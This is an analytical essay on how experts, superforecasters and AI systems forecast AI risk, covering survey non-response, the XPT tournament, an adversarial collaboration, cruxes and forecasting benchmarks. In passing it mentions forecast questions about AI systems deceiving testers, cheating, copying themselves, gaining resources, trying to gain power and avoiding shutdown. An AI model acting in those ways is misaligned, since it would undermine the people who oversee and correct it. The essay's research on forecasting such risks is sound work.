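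Some critics doubted that the AI experts knew enough about AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The organisers say their experts included well-published researchers from leading industrial and academic labs. Both accounts could be true, because McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

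If the XPT recruited too many experts who were already worried about AI, their median forecast overstates how worried AI experts are in general. If it recruited too few machine-learning researchers, its results don't show how well those researchers can forecast. Neither problem changes the score of a forecast that has already resolved.

### Who answers the surveys

Surveys of conference authors avoid some of this selection, because the organisers invite everyone who published at certain venues, whatever they think about the future. But most of the people invited don't reply.

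| Survey | Response rate | How non-respondents differed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 21% | Little difference in citations, seniority, gender or country |
| 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* | 20% | More cited; more often in industry |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 15% | More cited; more often women, in industry or in Asia |
| 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | 10% | No comparison reported |

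In the 2024 round of Grace's survey, the organisers analysed responses from only about 8% of the addresses they wrote to.

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to reply as the average person invited, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected powerful AI sooner and gave higher risks, so the lower response rate there would make the survey's timelines slightly too long and its risk estimates slightly too low.

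Like LEAP's weighting, such checks can't detect a difference of opinion between people who look the same on paper.

#### How wrong the 5% could be

In the 2023 survey's best-known result, the median researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to several claims that it is biased in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only about 5% of people who started the survey did not finish it. Even if those people, and those who skipped a question about extinction, had all been the least worried, the median would still be 5%.

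The same worst-case reasoning gives almost no reassurance about the 85% who never answered. About half of the respondents said 5% or more, which is about 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the others would have said so, to about 92.5%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible. Suppose worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others. If half of respondents said 5% or more, only one-third of all researchers would. The median for all researchers would then be below 5%, though not necessarily close to zero. So the dispute is about whether worried researchers were much more likely to reply.

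AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that people worried about AI were more likely to answer its survey. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and everyone could earn $50. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. This made no consistent difference to the response rate, though she says it wasn't a careful experiment. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people.

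Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given those effects little or very little thought, and their median was still 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the 5%. But the figure is also a poor guide to the real risk, because people who say they have barely considered the question give the same median.

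Some sceptics refused to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined because many seemed to assume an AI-doom perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation, but he answered it, so the results included his views. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that people with fewer emails, often junior ones, were more likely to reply. That would be consistent with the lower response rate among highly cited researchers.

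A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who were unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. The invitation was vague, which makes this less likely, but people who consider all speculation about AI's future a waste of time could still have guessed the topic and ignored it.

#### Asking the people who said no

One way to address non-response is to go back to the people who didn't answer. Müller and Bostrom tried this with a survey from 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). One speaker at an AI conference had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to explain their views. Three answered. All three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean for their group. Two also expected it earlier than the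 median, and one expected it later.

These answers don't support the worry that non-respondents expect AI later, but there are only three, and the 25 people who still didn't answer may include the firmest sceptics. Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50. If organisers chose them at random and the higher payment doubled the response rate, any change in the median forecast would show how the reluctant half differed from those who reply for $50.

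### Familiarity with safety ideas and concern about risk

Researchers may be sceptical of AI risk because they don't know the arguments for taking it seriously. Severin Field proposed this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, after asking AI professionals how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements. The table gives their average agreement with four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

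| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups almost agree that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagree much more about whether people could switch it off and whether current methods lead to AGI.

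Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from one fellowship in Cambridge. They may be typical of the people that fellowship selects, but they are a very weak basis for conclusions about safety research as a whole.

Many of the other experts didn't know basic ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (The study's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but according to the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

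People who knew more about the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The correlation may also come largely from the seven safety researchers. Suppose they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and the standard deviation of all the scores was 1.4 points. They alone would then produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 80 or so people.

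It's also unclear whether reading about AI risk makes people worried or worried people read more about it. Grace and colleagues mention the same problem with their finding that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates of the risk.

Severin Field ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read.

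If lack of knowledge were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. But they took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.84 standard deviations between two texts. It is also unclear whether weeks of study would have much more effect than a few paragraphs.

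The safety researchers, for their part, knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning, including some of its harder statistical models. Academics who have never heard of instrumental convergence may be missing an important argument, but safety researchers may not know of a reason it doesn't apply if they have never trained a large model.

### Whether selection means that a field is wrong

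Homeopaths and vaccine researchers usually already believed in what they chose to study, yet vaccines work and homeopathy doesn't. Knowing why a field's members agree with one another therefore doesn't show whether they are right.

Some people may have joined AI safety because they saw good evidence before others did. In the example with 1,000 graduates, the 100 worried ones might have read more carefully than the other 900. The field's average of 19.5% is much closer than the graduates' 4.8% if the true risk is 30%, but much further off if the true risk is 2%.

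Selection makes the members' agreement weaker evidence. If only worried graduates joined, the field's average would be 30% whether 100 of the 1,000 had been worried or only ten. Someone who hears that nearly all safety specialists consider AI dangerous therefore learns very little. It would be more informative to know what share of everyone who looked closely at the question became worried, including those who went into other work.

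Sceptics also select themselves. A machine-learning researcher who finds the case for AI risk silly will stop reading about it, and may refuse to fill in a survey about it. The low estimates outside AI safety come partly from people who didn't look into the subject because they already thought the risk was low. Critics who dismiss safety specialists because they are self-selected would have to discount the sceptics as well.

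Superforecasters chose to enter tournaments, and the organisers selected them for accuracy, a much better criterion than belief. But they earned their records on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions, and habits that work there may not work on AI. Suppose Carla gives every dramatic change a 20% chance and Dev gives every one 40%. If one in five such changes happens, Carla's Brier score is 0.16 and Dev's is 0.20 (lower is better), so Carla is more likely to become a superforecaster. If they give AI milestones the same probabilities and seven in ten happen, Carla scores 0.46 and Dev 0.30.

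McCluskey's experience in the XPT fits this. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. That suspicion would have led to accurate forecasts for most of the history of AI. But superforecasters can become less skeptical, since by 2026 those in LEAP expected some milestones earlier than the experts did.

Selection need not affect every group equally. People publish at machine-learning conferences for many reasons unrelated to human extinction, so a survey of them is a better measure of what AI researchers in general believe. But many of them have barely thought about extinction, while the people who have studied it most chose to do so partly because of what they already believed. A survey organiser can't fully avoid both problems.

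### How to tell selection from learning

The most direct test is to record people's views before they enter a field and again some years later. The difference between the field and everyone else then splits into three parts:

field's average now − graduates' average = selection on entry + selection by leaving + change of mind

For example, suppose all graduates average 4.8%, and those who enter AI safety average 12% on the day they start. Five years later, some have left. Those who remain averaged 14% when they started and now average 19.5%. Of the 14.7-point gap between them and all graduates, selection on entry accounts for 7.2 points, selection by leaving for 2, and change of mind for 5.5. No published study appears to have separated these effects for AI safety.

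Researchers would also have to follow people who didn't go into AI safety, because news about AI changes everyone's views. If other graduates' worry also rose by 5.5 points over the same five years, working in the field would have had no effect.

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could run a cleaner test by choosing among equally strong applicants by lottery. All of them would have wanted to join, so self-selection would affect the winners and the losers equally. With 100 people in each group, the organisers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups' later views.

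New members may adopt their colleagues' opinions because they respect them or want to fit in, rather than because they have learned something. To find out which, the organisers could ask the winners and losers to forecast results that will soon be known, such as how often the next model will deceive its testers in a standard safety test. If the winners become both more worried and more accurate, they have probably learned something. If they become more worried but forecast no better than the losers, pressure to agree with colleagues becomes a more likely explanation.

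## Panels that bring experts and forecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had safety specialists and superforecasters argue with each other for weeks or months, both to get better forecasts and to find out why the groups disagree. Safety specialists otherwise spend most of their time with people who share their worries, and superforecasters mostly compare notes with other superforecasters.

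### The XPT's four stages

Before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risks because participants take so long to find out whether they were right. The XPT's organisers therefore wanted good explanations as well as good forecasts. In their 2022 call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

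The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, so that experts talked to experts and superforecasters to superforecasters.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Each mixed team read the case that another team had written, and its members could revise their forecasts one last time.

This order helps to show who persuaded whom. If the experts' estimates had stayed the same in the second stage and dropped in the third, the superforecasters would have been the likely cause.

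*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, although nobody can yet measure that improvement for a question about 2100. They also gave bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, partly to test whether that skill is an early sign of long-range accuracy. People with the skill gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk, but it will take decades to learn whether they were right to do so.

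### Months of debate and few changed minds

At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others.

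If each group had trusted the other's judgement as much as its own, both should have ended up with about the same estimate. Averaging the two medians gives 1.7%, and averaging them as odds on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.1%. A superforecaster would have had to roughly triple their estimate to reach 1.1%.

The institute describes AI as the subject on which the groups were furthest apart, which is true in percentage points. The ratios look different:

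| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

Experts' probabilities for both dangers were seven to eight times those of superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so much of the gap may have little to do with AI. The groups could have started from different assumptions about how easily human civilisation could disappear, and news about language models would not settle that disagreement.

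The size of all these estimates is also doubtful. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would change the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate by a factor of a thousand.

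#### Why people didn't budge

Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the results online. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics. By the time feedback arrived, often more than a week later, he had forgotten his reasoning and had to work from his notes. His team had about a dozen members, most of them under anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that anyone changes their mind in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

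Each side also had a reason to distrust the other's expertise. The superforecasters had earned their records on questions about events at most about two years away, so an expert could reasonably doubt that those records applied to forecasts for 2100. But the experts had no long-range record either, and many had been worried about these risks before they joined. Without evidence of which kind of knowledge produces better forecasts over 80 years, participants could listen to the other side's arguments and still keep their own forecasts.

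The participants most and least worried about AI had very different expectations for the century, but disagreement about the near future explains surprisingly little of that difference. One reader quoted the full report as finding high agreement between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In its next project, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to rule out low engagement as an explanation. It ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find what would settle their disagreement. The institute published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

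The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The 11 people in the concerned group were all domain experts, referred by the wider Effective Altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. So the study can't show what experts in general believe. The concerned group's median was several times the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave, though this study's question was slightly broader. Its definition of "existential catastrophe" covered extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

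Participants read background material, held video calls and summarised each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even the five-point drop was only partly due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

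The institute set out four possible explanations for the disagreement and checked each against what happened. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, rejects the idea that people hadn't engaged or hadn't understood each other. He is convincing about understanding, since each side could state the other's arguments well. He also sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have resolved the disagreement when 50 to 100 didn't, but that view is a guess, if a reasonable one.

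He had most hoped to confirm that the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030, since the argument could then have been settled soon. That explanation mostly failed too, and the remaining ones were different long-term expectations and different views of how the world works.

#### What the groups still disagreed about

Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics thought this slightly more likely than the concerned group did.

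| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI above human level in over 95% of domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| A severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The severe outcomes in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a large fall in human well-being. People whose estimates had differed by a factor of more than 150 gave estimates that differed by a factor of 1.3 when the forecast covered a thousand years.

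They may have disagreed about more than timing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, roughly nineteen times their 0.12%. So the sceptics must also have thought that the danger would start late, or that the bad outcomes would mostly stop short of existential catastrophe. Some argued that killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, and that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones.

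The 405-year gap in the last row is harder to interpret. One reader asked whether humans would count as "displaced" if they followed the advice of AI systems that faithfully served them, or if they gradually turned themselves into something artificial. The institute says it doesn't fully understand why the sceptics expect such a long wait between powerful AI and AI being in charge.

The two groups reached these numbers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group compared the arrival of much more capable AI to the arrival of humans on most continents, which was followed by the extinction of many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor basis for forecasts. The superforecasters' records support their caution on ordinary questions, but theory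 might be the only basis for forecasting an event without precedent.

Some people who gave low estimates still took the risk seriously. One person in the sceptical camp wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Finding questions that could change someone's mind

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They proposed events that might happen by 2030, estimated how likely each was, and said what they would believe about the risk if it happened and if it didn't.

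The institute then calculated how much each person should expect to learn. One simple way to do this uses the Brier score. The expected improvement from learning the answer is

value = P(yes) × (risk if yes − risk now)² + P(no) × (risk if no − risk now)²

The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The value is then

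0.2 × 0.188² + 0.8 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0088

Someone who learned for certain whether the catastrophe would occur would gain 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Learning the answer to the crux would therefore gain them almost 5% as much.

The other example is a sceptic at 1%, who also gives a crux a 20% chance and would move to 3.37% if the crux came true or 0.41% if it didn't. By the same formula, this crux is worth only 1.4% as much as knowing the full answer, because squaring makes small probabilities count for very little. A logarithmic measure, which treats tripling a small risk as a big change, gives about 5% for the first person and 9.5% for the second, which fits the institute's own range of 5–10% for these examples much better. At least half the participants in each group had a crux this informative.

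#### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Both sides can learn something from the answer to a crux without moving closer together, so the institute also calculated how much each crux would narrow the gap between them. The most effective was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

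An invented pair shows where a number like that comes from. Nina puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a finding of dangerous abilities has a 40% chance, and would then say 28%, or otherwise 23%. Omar gives the finding a 1% chance. It would raise his estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If the finding's real probability is halfway between theirs, at 20.5%, the expected gap afterwards is

0.205 × 27 + 0.795 × 22.9 ≈ 23.7 points

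The gap was 24.9 points before, so it is expected to shrink by about 5%. But if Omar had agreed with Nina that the finding had a 40% chance, his overall estimate would have been 0.46%, and the gap would have been 24.5 points both before the answer and, on average, after it. As long as Nina's estimate stays above Omar's whatever the answer is, learning it brings them closer on average only if they disagree about what it will be. If both sides make the same predictions for 2030, as the XPT's participants largely did, then what happens by 2030 won't resolve much of their disagreement.

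Measuring the gap in percentage points also obscures how much the sceptics could learn. If the finding came, the gap between Nina and Omar would grow to 27 points, even though Omar's estimate would have risen tenfold. Karger reports that the real sceptics gave this event about a 1% chance and would have moved from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. That would have been the start of a serious change of mind, though it barely affects the score.

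The institute had hoped for better cruxes, but it points out that a very good one is unlikely to exist. If people knew of a single question that would probably end their disagreement, they would already disagree less.

Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were often about research on keeping AI under control, and one was about a war between major powers, which might set off a race to build AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about seeing an AI try to gain power. AI's near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in capabilities, though often debated, were weak cruxes for both groups.

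Each side also said it would learn a lot from whether its own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly because trusted peers would have had a good reason. But everyone in a group could also wait for the others to change their minds first, so that no one ever does.

The institute doesn't appear to have announced that any of the cruxes has resolved, and most of the project's questions run until 2030.

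#### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way of generating questions than brainstorming. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, which produced 75 questions arranged in trees. Someone building a tree starts with an event that would change their view of AI risk, then asks what they would most want to know next if it happened and if it didn't.

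Suppose Priya puts the risk at 10%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be running whole research projects by 2028. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 16%; otherwise she would lower it to 4%. Learning the answer would therefore reduce her expected error, as measured by the Brier score, by 0.0036.

If AI is running research projects, Priya would next want to know whether outside testers can reliably catch it cheating. She thinks there is a 50% chance that they can, which would bring her forecast back down to 4%. If they can't, it would rise to 28%. This question is worth 0.0144 if it comes up and 0.0072 on average, since it comes up only half the time. That is still twice as much as the first question, and she might never have thought of it if she had only considered the world as it is today.

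Building a tree takes a lot of judgement. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, and ten have 1,024. People also have to estimate what they would believe in situations they have never been in, and nobody can check most of those estimates. In the collaboration, the institute didn't ask how the cruxes were related, so it can't say how participants should update if several happen together.

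### What mixing adds

Bringing experts and generalists together could improve a forecast in several ways. The groups could learn from each other, their opposite mistakes could cancel out when their forecasts are averaged, or the combined panel could do better just because it has more people.

Adding more people to a panel helps little once it is reasonably large. Adding a second group can help much more if it makes different mistakes. If people's errors correlate at 0.3 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, averaging two large groups is as accurate as averaging five independent people, compared with 3.3 for one large group.

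On the XPT's six settled questions, experts and forecasters erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have cancelled the errors. Both groups expected too little progress on the three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, and too much on hydrogen and carbon capture. When two forecasts err in the same direction, their average can't beat the better one, though it can protect someone who doesn't know which group to trust. Six questions are very few, and errors might cancel more often elsewhere.

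The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts a lot during the tournament, which is better evidence that information passed between people. But they may have learned from the news rather than from the experts.

One drawback of discussion is that people who have discussed a question for months start to make the same mistakes. If discussion raised the correlation between the groups' errors from 0.1 to 0.25, the combined panel would drop from the equivalent of five independent people to 3.6. Discussion would have to improve individual forecasts enough to make up for this, and it often does. Good Judgment points to randomized trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat people working alone, though those trials didn't test whether adding experts to a team of generalists helps.

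A test could randomly assign people to teams of the same size, some made up only of superforecasters and others half superforecasters and half experts. Some teams of each kind would discuss their forecasts, while the rest would never talk and researchers would simply average their members' forecasts. If the mixed teams were more accurate than the superforecaster teams without discussion, that would suggest that the two groups make different mistakes or that the experts were more accurate to begin with. If discussion helped the mixed teams more than it helped the superforecaster teams, that would suggest that useful information had passed between the groups. The XPT can't separate these effects because everyone went through its stages in the same order, so later forecasts also benefited from later news.

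### AI systems as forecasters

A panel can now include AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, gets forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them.

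The institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the three from xAI and Google DeepMind. If those three were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. These "statistically indistinguishable" results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference.

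Some ForecastBench questions come automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on the first kind in May. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no named AI system had done before.

As Good Judgment complains, the human score still dates from 2024. The institute concedes that it relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects that its forecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. This is a strong objection to any claim that AI has beaten superforecasters at their best, but a weaker one to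 the narrower claim that AI now matches their performance in that one round.

#### Copying the market

On the market questions, an AI system could do well by repeating the market price. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* compares all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market price and finds that 442 (84%) did worse and none demonstrably did better. If the leading systems and the superforecasters are both close to the market, their similar scores don't show that they reason equally well.

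Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market, on which it relied heavily. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is a tiny sample, and a 100% forecast would have scored very badly had it been wrong.

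#### Metaculus's tournaments

In each round of its FutureEval series, Metaculus has a team of its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as AI systems built by many developers. The Pros and the AI systems forecast at the same time, which avoids comparing AI with an out-of-date human score. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the Pros' average lead per question over the AI team.

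| Round | Pros' lead in points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer lead had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Either side could have been ahead by that much, but a lead like the one in 2025 is very unlikely. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's statement that its Pros led every round by a large margin, but that stopped being true in spring 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass the Pros by mid-2027.

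In the summer, four of the ten Pros still ranked above every AI system. A larger team can also be less accurate. A team of the ten best AI systems drew level with the Pros, while a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by 12 points per question, presumably because the weaker systems lowered its score.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open summer forecasting competition, for the first time in September, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, treats such results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Even so, he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He attributes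 the change mostly to the amount of work they can do. One system, for example, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files to answer a single question.

#### Forecasting AI itself

None of this shows that AI systems are good at forecasting AI. Metaculus includes AI among its subjects but gave no separate score for AI questions when it launched FutureEval. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI systems and AI researchers on the same questions about AI.

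Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. That summer, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. By late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems.

Good forecasters should see one in twenty of their 5% events happen, so this miss alone proves little. Some of the experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to think the repeated misses are one big mistake about the pace of progress since 2022, and expect forecasts to be too high as often as too low from now on. Others suspect that in AI, starting from base rates does worse than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. If they are right, careful forecasters will keep guessing too low even after adjusting for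 past surprises. The 2025 benchmark survey, whose medians were about right overall, favours the first view, while the Millennium forecast favours the second.

Telling an AI system to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what fast progress would imply for each. Its forecasts would then reflect an optimist's general outlook without any of an expert's detailed knowledge.

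AI systems could eventually be very useful for finding cruxes, since they could work through the 1,024 branches of a ten-question tree at little cost. But each branch is a conditional forecast, about what will happen if something else does. AI systems did significantly worse on such forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around late 2025. The researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test. They are also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.
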